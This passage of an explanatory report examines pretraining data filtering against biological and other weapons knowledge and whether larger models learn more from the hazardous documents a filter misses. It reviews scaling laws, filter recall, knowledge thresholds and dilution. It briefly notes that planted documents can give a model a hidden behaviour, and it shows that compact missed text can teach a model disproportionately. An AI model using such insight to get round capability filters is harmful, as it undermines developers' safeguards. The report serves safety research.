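# How model size changes what a small amount of hazardous training data teaches

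## What is being measured when a little hazardous data teaches a model something?

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on chosen subjects from the data a developer first trains a language model on. Developers use it mainly to limit what models learn about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reasoning that a model trained without papers on dangerous viruses should give poor guidance on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities, and adds that the link between training data and the resulting capabilities is still only partly understood.

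Every filter misses some hazardous data, meaning training text that helps a model acquire a dangerous capability, and the model trains on what the filter misses. If this data teaches large models more than small ones, a filter that is good enough for this year's models may not be good enough for the next, larger generation. Published results on whether it does seem to conflict, partly because researchers have described different measurements in the same words, so this report starts with what they measured.

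### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. This process is the same for a virology paper as for a soup recipe. If a developer doesn't want the model to learn virology, the obvious way is to leave virology papers out of the training text.

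Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The model's loss on virology is the average over many virology papers. A low loss is a fair sign that the model has learned the subject.

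Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Real runs can use more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text related to biological threats. They used about 8.3 operations per parameter per token rather than six, largely because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory.

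Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of a scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C can stand for model size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale gets under, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss drops. The exponents are tiny. In the original fits, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, α was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works out what that means: doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. A small difference in loss can therefore stand for a huge difference in compute, which will matter when the headline numbers arrive.

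The same fits showed that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Larger models therefore have higher sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from each example, which is why missed data is a worry.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's fits favoured very big models trained on fairly modest amounts of text, but later work reversed that advice. *Position* (2025), a paper on making models smaller, cites a 70-billion-parameter model that was trained on more data and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. The resulting rule of thumb for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger gets ten times the text and needs a hundred times the compute. Most experiments on filtering and size follow this rule, though O'Brien's models, trained on 550 billion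 tokens, had about 80 tokens per parameter.

### How a filter works, and what high recall costs

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design, which they tried at Anthropic. A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, scores every document for harmfulness. The developer picks a threshold, deletes the documents that score above it, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

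Recall is the share of all hazardous data that the filter catches, and one minus recall is its false negative rate. Precision is the share of the removed text that was hazardous. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the scores of hazardous and harmless documents overlap. For example, a vaccine paper and a paper on making a virus more transmissible share most of their vocabulary. To remove the last few hazardous documents, which have low scores, a developer also has to remove many harmless documents with similar scores. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between missing some hazardous data and losing useful data as inevitable.

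Shilov and colleagues' example is O'Brien's filter, whose first stage, a simple keyword list, has 44% precision at 98% recall. They mistakenly attribute those figures to a classifier. O'Brien's team had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on threat-related biology, and the list flags any document containing two or more of them. In the fuller version of the filter, a classifier then reviews the flagged documents and releases the ones that look harmless.

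The test set held about 30,300 documents, of which 10,809 were hazardous by the team's definition. The keyword list flagged roughly 10,600 of those and missed about 190. It also flagged about 13,500 harmless documents.

Neither percentage carries over to a real corpus. The web pages in the test set all came from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so every hazardous web page was bound to count as a catch and every harmless one as a false alarm. Consistent with this, the reported precision rises to 58% without the web pages, while the number of misses stays at about 190. The 98% therefore measures recall only on scientific papers and machine-written versions of them as articles, lectures and exams. It doesn't account for hazardous forum posts that use none of the 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues list the heavy reliance on scientific papers as a limitation of their labelled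 data.

Precision has a different problem, which is that hazardous documents made up over a third of the test set but must be far rarer on the open web. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents in the real pretraining corpus. If one document in a thousand were hazardous (a round number for illustration), then even with perfect recall, only about 1.2% of the deleted documents would be hazardous.

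Adding a classifier recovers some of the documents that a keyword list removes, but it risks missing hazardous ones. For the higher-quality text that O'Brien's team used at the end of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96%, and a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.02%. The team chose the very low threshold because it preferred over-filtering to misses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) mostly set the threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives the two equal weight. That is sensible for an experiment on removing medical knowledge, but it would be an odd choice for nerve agents. They also filtered individual tokens, not just whole documents, so they could remove one clinical sentence from a travel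 article and keep the rest.

The thresholds commercial developers use are mostly unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often omit even the amount of data filtered.

### Loss, knowledge, ability and uplift

Suppose some missed data does get through and a researcher reports that the model learned from it. That could mean at least four things.

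Saying that a model learned something from hazardous data could mean that its loss on the subject fell. Loss is easy to measure and quite informative. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, looked at sample sentences token by token and found that removing virology from a model raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary grammar. But loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that it ignores whether that token ranks above the wrong ones. The probability of the right answer can rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, which greatly lowers the loss on that word, while the model still almost never produces it.

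Learning something could mean scoring higher on a knowledge benchmark. The common one here is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Scores on such tests reflect test-taking skill as well as knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and that three models got between 50% and 55% right without seeing the questions. They removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and kept 868.

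Being able to do a task takes more than knowing facts about it. A model may know which mutations appeared in a study but be unable to plan an experiment, notice that it has failed and work out why. O'Brien's paper acknowledges that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge and does not measure biorisk capability. Rathi and Radford raise a similar problem for filters. A classifier finds text about a subject, but some of the text that builds an ability may not look like the subject at all. Task scores also need not follow the smooth curves that loss follows. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that narrower metrics can change abruptly with scale, or even reverse.

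Finally, uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a dangerous task with the model, compared with the same person working without it but with access to libraries and search engines. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer. But they point out that when a model has to find the dangerous passage with a search tool, the user could have run the same search, so the uplift is probably limited.

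Nearly all the evidence on how the effects of filtering change with model size concerns loss, because loss gives a usable number at every size. Rathi and Radford tried medical benchmarks on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to give a signal. They therefore ran those tests only on their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, which can't show a trend. Roland and colleagues defend loss as a strong predictor of performance on other tests, though they concede that it may not give the complete picture. Their defence seems fair for general ability, but it is much less certain for rare, specialised tasks such as the dangerous ones.

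Most of these experiments also use a proxy domain, a harmless subject standing in for a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain, the subject that the model should not learn. Neighbouring biology belongs to the retain domain, which the model should keep.

### Turning a gap in loss into compute

Differences in loss are hard to compare across model sizes, because a gap of 0.1 may correspond to a few hours of training for a small model and months for a large one. Two research groups have therefore converted loss into compute, using methods that look similar but differ in an important respect.

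Rathi and Radford use compute slowdown: how many times less training compute an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model on the forget domain. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot loss against compute. Then they take the filtered model's loss, find the point on the unfiltered curve with the same loss, and read off the compute there. If the filtered model took 10^20 operations and the curve reaches the same loss at 10^18, the slowdown is 100. (The formula in their appendix has the fraction the other way up, unfiltered over filtered. The 7,000-fold slowdown in their abstract is the inverse of that.)

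Slowdowns can be very large because the exponents relating loss to compute are so small. With the compute exponent of 0.05 from the original scaling laws, and ignoring the loss floor, a filtered model whose loss is 10% higher than an unfiltered one's has a slowdown of 1.1^20, or nearly 7. At 20% higher, the slowdown is about 38. Medical text has its own exponent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much converting loss to compute magnifies a gap. A slowdown in the thousands is a real setback for the filtered model, but it doesn't mean the model knows thousands of times less.

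Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio instead. For a model M and a dataset D,

CR(M, D) = s(ℓ(M, D)) / s(ℓ(B, D))

Here ℓ(M, D) is the final loss of model M on dataset D, B is a baseline model of the same size trained on everything, and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps at which the baseline reached loss ℓ. To find s, the researchers test the baseline about a hundred times during training and fit a curve through the results, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each dataset. Solving for the step count gives s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀. A ratio of 1 means the model did as well as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio of 0.4 means it did as well as the baseline had 40% of the way through training. A lower ratio on the forget domain means stronger removal, while the developer wants a ratio close to 1 on the retain domain.

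The compute ratio of 0.4 cannot be inverted to give a slowdown of 2.5. The ratio is measured along one baseline's training run, at one model size, while the slowdown is measured across a family of finished models of different sizes. A large model stopped early is not equivalent to a small model trained to the end. The two groups' results can agree in direction, but their magnitudes are not comparable.

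Both measures are also relative to an unfiltered model. In a hypothetical example, filtering raises a small model's virology loss from 3.0 to 3.3 and a large model's from 2.0 to 2.8. The gap is wider for the large model, but after filtering it still predicts virology papers better than the small model trained on all of them. Filtering can therefore set a larger model back further and still leave it with more knowledge of virology than a smaller one. For misuse risk, the filtered model's absolute level of knowledge matters at least as much as the gap.

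### Share, count and recall

The amount of missed data in a training run follows from four quantities:

missed tokens = parameters × tokens per parameter × hazardous share × (1 − recall)

Suppose that 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous, that the filter's recall is 98%, and that training is compute-optimal at 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens. Before filtering, 20 million of those tokens are hazardous, and the filter misses 0.4 million of them. A model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens. Before filtering, 2 billion of those are hazardous, and the filter misses 40 million. The amount of missed data grows a hundredfold even though the filter's recall stays the same.

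The biothreat-related papers in O'Brien's experiments are about 6,200 tokens each. At that length, the smaller model has trained on the equivalent of about 65 papers, and the larger one on about 6,400.

A developer might insist that the larger model see no more hazardous tokens than the smaller one did. The filter could then miss only 0.4 million of 2 billion hazardous tokens, or one in 5,000, which requires a recall of 99.98%. That recall would be hard to verify. On a test set with 10,809 hazardous documents, like O'Brien's, the filter would miss about two, and chance in the choice of test documents could make that four or zero. Precision would also presumably fall sharply as recall rose from 98% to 99.98%.

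All of this assumes that hazardous text grows along with the corpus, which it may not. Suppose that only 20 million hazardous tokens exist, and that the smaller model's corpus already contained them all. The larger corpus then adds 1.98 trillion tokens, none of them hazardous. At 98% recall, the filter still misses 0.4 million hazardous tokens, but their share of the corpus falls a hundredfold, from 20 per million tokens to 0.2 per million.

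| What stays fixed as the model grows | Missed by 1B-parameter model's filter | Missed by 100B-parameter model's filter | Missed share of corpus, 1B to 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous share (0.1%) and recall (98%) | 0.4 million tokens | 40 million tokens | 0.002% to 0.002% |
| Missed count, with hazardous share still at 0.1% | 0.4 million (98% recall) | 0.4 million (99.98% recall) | 0.002% to 0.00002% |
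| Hazardous stock (20 million tokens) and recall (98%) | 0.4 million tokens | 0.4 million tokens | 0.002% to 0.00002% |

Whether the problem gets worse with model size depends on what stays fixed. If the hazardous share and the filter's recall are fixed, the larger model is trained on a hundred times more hazardous text at the same concentration. If the count is fixed, it is trained on the same amount at a hundredth of the concentration, and whether that is worse depends on whether learning follows the number of examples or their share of the whole. Fixed recall alone is compatible with either outcome. How the count came to be fixed also matters to the developer, who doesn't have to do anything if hazardous text is scarce but may find it impossible to build a filter with 99.98% recall.

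Experiments differ in how they set the amount of hazardous or proxy data, sometimes within a single paper. When Roland and colleagues went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they kept the text on their proxy subjects at 1% of the size of the main corpus, so the amount of that text grew a hundredfold with the models. In the same experiments, they tested how easily further training could restore a missing subject, using about half a million tokens at every model size, an amount that shrank a hundredfold relative to pretraining. Shilov and colleagues varied the false negative rate directly, by leaving a chosen percentage of the forget data unlabelled.

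Which case fits a real developer depends on where the extra text comes from. Crawling more of the same web probably keeps the hazardous share about the same. A developer who already has every published virology paper and adds code and fiction is much closer to the fixed-stock case. The answer may well differ by subject too, since the technical literature on a single family of pathogens can run out long before general discussion of poisons does.

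## Why might a larger model learn more from the same few documents?

A larger model can learn more than a smaller one from the hazardous documents a filter missed, even when both train on the same data. The idea goes back to the first scaling experiments, but those measured average loss over all text. Most of the experiments closest to the filtering problem, which mix a small body of knowledge into a large corpus, date from 2025 and 2026. They also show which factors work against the larger model's advantage.

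### Early results, 2020 to 2024

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and combined the effects of size and data on the loss in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and the rest are fitted constants. Putting in the constants from their separate fits for size and data gives the amount of text each model would need:

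| Parameters | Tokens to reach a loss of 2.9 | Tokens to reach a loss of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | never reaches it |
| 1 billion | 0.84 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.75 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.73 billion | 3.5 billion |

The loss values apply only to Kaplan's corpus and tokenizer, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. For the easier target, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters barely reduces the amount of text needed. For the harder one, the 1-billion-parameter model needs over twice as much text as the 10-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model never reaches the target. Size helps most with material near the limit of what a smaller model can learn. This advantage in sample efficiency has held up in later work, unlike Kaplan's advice on how to allocate compute.

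Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has retained anything from a particular document. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed. Larger models might complete more passages because they are better at predicting text in general, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. At around 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-2 completed 6% of the passages and GPT-Neo completed 40%.

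The 40% comes from a sample chosen to over-represent repeated passages, and the models rarely reproduced anything that occurred only a few times. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms that memorization grows with model size and repetition, and adds that models of all sizes memorize structurally complex text less when it is rarely repeated. A virology paper that gets past a filter is probably complex and rare, so a developer can learn little about it from these results on verbatim copying.

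Someone misusing a model wants a document's content rather than its exact wording. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia set. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many documents but barely changed on questions with few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

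For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need a quadrillion parameters to do well. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions of graded obscurity, and accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size. Newer models of a given size recalled no more rare facts than older ones, although their reasoning had improved greatly. Li's running example is a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest as real but gave made-up names for its challenges. By April 2026, several leading models could list real challenges from several years.

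Model size and a topic's frequency also combine in a fairly simple way to predict recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics, which ranged from fewer than 50 publications to millions, and checked whether the references were real. An S-shaped curve based on the logarithms of model size and publication count accounted for 60% of the variation in the results. The researchers suggest that facts share a model's internal dimensions and interfere with one another. On this account, a model recalls a fact once its signal exceeds the interference, and more text on a topic strengthens the signal while more parameters reduce the interference.

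Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They trained models only on synthetic biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. By either estimate, the data a filter misses would easily fit in the model. In the earlier example, a filter misses 0.4 million tokens in the training text of a 1-billion-parameter model. Even at a generous 4 bits per token, those tokens contain 1.6 million bits, while the model could store about 2 billion.

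Competition from other text limits learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for each useful one, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell 20-fold. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was slightly lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a marker at the start of every useful document, much as a web page might carry its site's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

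### A threshold in model size and in mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed the same kind of biographies into real web text. Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the wording varied each time a biography appeared. A model got credit for a fact only if it completed a sentence about the person with exactly the right answer, and random guessing would score 0.44%. The main variable was the mixing ratio, r, the share of all training tokens that comes from the biographies.

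They first held the ratio fixed, at values from 0.1 to 0.4, and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. Small models learned almost nothing about the 320,000 people. Past a certain size, accuracy rose sharply to over 60%, and that size was larger when the ratio was lower. A small test model can therefore show no learning at a ratio where a larger one learns most of the facts.

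Raising the ratio while holding model size fixed gave a similar result. The accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters stayed at 0.4%, the level of guessing, for ratios up to 0.2. It then rose to 0.8% at a ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 28% at 0.35, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45, which is more a steep climb past a threshold than a sudden jump. The change was sharper with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, where accuracy was near zero at a ratio of 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. The same thresholds appeared in the loss, so they aren't just a product of all-or-nothing marking.

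Gu and colleagues also saw the effect of the ratio in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the evidence is thinner. They trained the largest model on only 10,000 biographies and for only 1 billion tokens, while compute-optimal training would have used about 138 billion tokens. The evidence for a jump with model size comes entirely from models of 410 million parameters or fewer. Because of the cost, the team also repeated few runs with different random seeds, though three repeats of the 70-million-parameter experiment agreed closely.

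Small models can fail to learn the documents even when trained for longer. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model for 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original run, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. They trained a 410-million-parameter model for 128 billion tokens, with about 200 appearances per biography. Accuracy stayed near zero in both. In other runs with the 70-million-parameter model, the training needed to reach 40% accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/r as the ratio r fell, and then much faster. At a ratio of 0.25, the model needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential curve predicted.

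The models weren't short of storage capacity either. The five answers about each person carry about 46 bits of information, given the number of possible dates, cities, universities, majors and employers, so the answers for 320,000 people total roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold up to 140 million bits.

### Why a model with room to spare learns nothing

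Gu and colleagues explain this by treating training as a knapsack problem. A model has a limited capacity of M bits, and sufficiently long training fills it with whatever reduces the average loss most. How the model divides that capacity between web text and biographies therefore depends on how much an additional bit used for each would reduce the loss.

Each bit a model stores about the biographies reduces its average loss by the same amount. Suppose biographies make up a fraction r of the training mixture, and a given fact appears within them with frequency p. The fact's frequency in the whole mixture is r·p, and each bit stored about it reduces the average loss by r·p. All the biographical facts are equally frequent, so this reduction stays the same as the model stores more of them.

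The value of a bit spent on web text falls as the model grows. Web text contains an enormous range of patterns, some very common and useful, others less so, and loss on it follows the same kind of scaling law as before:

F(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

Here C is the loss floor, not compute. One more bit lowers the loss on web text by about A·α·M^(−α−1), the steepness of this curve. Web text makes up a share 1 − r of the mixture, so the bit lowers the mixture's loss by (1 − r) times that amount.

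In a small model, a bit of web text is worth more than a bit of biography, and the web text takes all the capacity. The facts stay out however long training goes on, because more training changes neither value. As the model grows, it has already absorbed the most useful web patterns and the next ones are worth less. At some size the two values meet:

(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1) = r · p

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the critical mixing ratio is

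r_threshold ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1))

The critical frequency of a single fact in the whole corpus, f = r·p, therefore follows

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so M can stand for model size. Beyond the threshold, all additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all. Storing the facts in the 320,000 biographies takes only about 15 million bits, so the change looks abrupt on a graph where model size rises by factors of ten.

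To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues built a set of 10,000 biographies in 100 groups of widely differing frequency and mixed it into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For models of several sizes, they went down the groups from the most to the least frequent until accuracy fell below 80%, and took the frequency of that group as the threshold. The threshold fell as model size to the power 1.152. The theory predicted 1.283, since the fitted α for their web text was 0.283. (Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, comes from a fit without a floor and would predict 1.076.)

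They then tested real facts using PopQA, 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata. Counting how often each fact occurs in a training corpus is hard, so they used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page instead. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. In three families of open models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families, so the result supports the form of the law more than any particular exponent. The fit is also loose. When the team used the law to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

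### How a small model loses what it has just learned

The knapsack argument describes where training ends up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, looked at how it gets there. They began with a simplified problem, a mixture of 32 regression tasks of differing frequency, and proved that the best model of limited width keeps the features with the highest value of

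u = π · λ

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. As in Gu's argument, rare material comes last in line, and only a wider model gets far enough down the list to reach it.

Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then reintroduced it in one larger batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned something from each of these batches, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next one arrived. Wider models kept part of what they had learned and built on it. The researchers attribute this to reduced interference. A wide model has already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produce only weak updates, which leave the rare task's features intact.

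Real language models behaved much the same way. The team trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added examples of two invented tasks, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer, and they also solved examples that weren't in the training data.

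The researchers could see some of the interference in the parameter updates. They compared the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve at the comparison task with the direction in which ordinary text was pushing them. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters used for the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001.

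Huang and colleagues present this as a partial explanation, alongside sample efficiency and storage capacity. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters, models trained for very long relative to their size, or extremely rare tasks, and missed data may well be extremely rare.

### Dilution by clean text

Adding clean text to a corpus makes each missed document a smaller share of it, which makes the document harder to learn. The best direct evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, repeating individual items up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

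The 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted text less well from the larger corpus on nearly every test, even though both corpora contained the same number of copies. Experiments that plant documents to give a model a hidden behaviour have instead suggested that a fixed number of documents is enough regardless of corpus size. Gu's experiments on batch size agree with Wei's result, since learning depended on how often a biography appeared per token, not per training step. But model size still mattered. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion one from the same number of copies, and it needed fewer copies before memorization was measurable.

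Timing also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted the text only during the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten it by the end. When they inserted it only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same text was spread over the whole run. It is therefore probably worse for a filter to miss hazardous documents in the final stage of training, where developers often concentrate their best technical text, than at the start.

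Gu's law lets us compare the effects of model size and dilution. If the number of missed documents stays fixed while the model and its corpus grow together, as in compute-optimal training, the frequency of each missed fact falls in proportion to 1/N. The threshold frequency falls slightly faster, in proportion to 1/N^(α+1), so the larger model has a slight advantage. The table shows the result for a hundredfold increase in parameters, using the measured exponent of 1.152 and the predicted one of 1.283.

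| What happens to the data | Frequency of each missed fact | Frequency relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed share stays fixed | unchanged | rises 200- to 370-fold |
| Missed count stays fixed, corpus grows 100-fold | falls 100-fold | rises 2- to 4-fold |
| Missed count stays fixed, corpus grows 1,000-fold | falls 1,000-fold | falls 3- to 5-fold |

If the share of hazardous documents missed stays fixed, the effect of model size far outweighs dilution. If the number missed stays fixed, the outcome depends on how fast the corpus grows, and dilution can outweigh size when a developer trains on many more tokens per parameter than before.

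The result in the middle row depends on the exponent being above 1, and Gu's main runs suggest that it might not be. After 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model was just starting to learn when each biography made up about one token in a million. The 410-million-parameter model, at a ratio of 0.2, learned well with 720,000 biographies and hardly at all with 800,000, which puts its threshold at about one token in 3.8 million. So a model six times larger had a threshold only about 3.5 times lower, which gives an exponent of about 0.7. With that exponent, dilution in the middle row would outweigh the lower threshold by a factor of four. These runs aren't a fair test of a law about fully trained models, since the larger model saw each biography fewer times. But a commercial model may see a missed document only once or twice, so it isn't fully trained on that document either.

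In Smith's data, within three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality of recall by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a tenfold increase in a topic's publications raised it by only 0.08. If diluting a topic in a larger corpus had the same effect as moving to a topic with proportionally fewer publications, growing the model and the corpus together would still improve recall. This comparison probably overstates the larger model's advantage, because a topic with ten times the publications also has many more facts in it, so each fact is repeated less than ten times as often.

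### From invented biographies to hazardous documents

In Gu's main experiments, biographies made up 10% to 45% of the training text, far more than the hazardous data in the earlier example (0.1% before filtering and 0.002% afterwards). A comparison is still possible because the derivation depends on how often each fact appears, not on the ratio alone. With 320,000 biographies at a ratio of 0.3, each biography accounts for about one token in a million, and each of its five facts for about one in 5 million.

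A hazardous fact that takes 20 tokens to state and appears once in every 20 billion tokens has a frequency of one in a billion. That is nearly 200 times lower than the frequency the 70-million-parameter model needed. If the measured exponent of 1.152 held at larger model sizes and the fact's frequency stayed the same, the fact would cross the threshold at about 7 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.7, it would take over 100 billion. This extrapolates too far from invented biographies to be a forecast, but it suggests that the thresholds could matter at the sizes of real models and for facts as rare as those in missed data.

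Hazardous knowledge also differs from biographies in ways that probably make it easier to learn. An invented person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else, and the proof assumes that the facts share no information with the web text. But virology overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, which the developer wants to keep. A model that already knows how viruses replicate needs fewer additional bits to store a result about one particular virus, so its threshold for that result may be lower.

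The sharp jump is less likely to carry over to mixed material, where Gu and colleagues expect it to blur because each fact or procedure has its own difficulty and frequency, and therefore its own threshold. Average loss on virology could then fall smoothly with model size while individual facts went from unknown to known quite abruptly. A developer watching only the average would miss these abrupt changes.

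Gu's team raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from 0.4% to 37% by discarding half of the 1.28 million biographies while keeping the mixing ratio at 0.2, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. A filter doesn't repeat the documents it misses, so this result isn't evidence that filtering could backfire. The team's other method of improving learning is more worrying. They added short summaries, giving just name, birth date and occupation, to a set of real Wikipedia biographies without raising the total share of biographical text. When the summaries came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A compact table or list that a filter misses could therefore teach a model more than we would expect from its token count.

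A model can be dangerous because of the procedures it learns as well as the facts, but the evidence on procedures is limited to very simple ones. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope of a line and, separately, of finding the largest of 30 numbers. For the second task, the examples made up less than 0.01% of the training text, even at the highest ratio reported. A 70-million-parameter model still reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorized the answers. So a model can learn a simple procedure when the examples make up a share of its training text much closer to that of real hazardous data.

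Ordinary pretraining also provides some evidence. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four OLMo-2 models as they learn to compare entities. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters only learned a shortcut based on position. The 13-billion-parameter model switched to the correct method after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model switched after 400 billion. Size clearly affected whether and when the models learned the procedure, but the study did not make the relevant text rare.

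None of these tasks is much like planning an experiment and working out why it failed. Memorized material doesn't readily turn into skill, either. When Wei and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training text, their models got better at those questions but hardly improved on new ones of the same kind. The size at which a model acquires a procedure may also change over time. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, and found that this holds for reasoning and other procedural skills but not for rare facts. An estimate of the smallest model that can learn a hazardous procedure could therefore be out of date within a year, even if the threshold for facts has not changed.

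## Does filtering hold a larger model back more or less?

In the two main studies of this question, filtering set larger models further back than smaller ones, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. One might expect the opposite if larger models learn more from rare text. The larger filtered models still predicted text on the missing subjects better than the smaller filtered models did.

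### Filtering whole documents or single tokens

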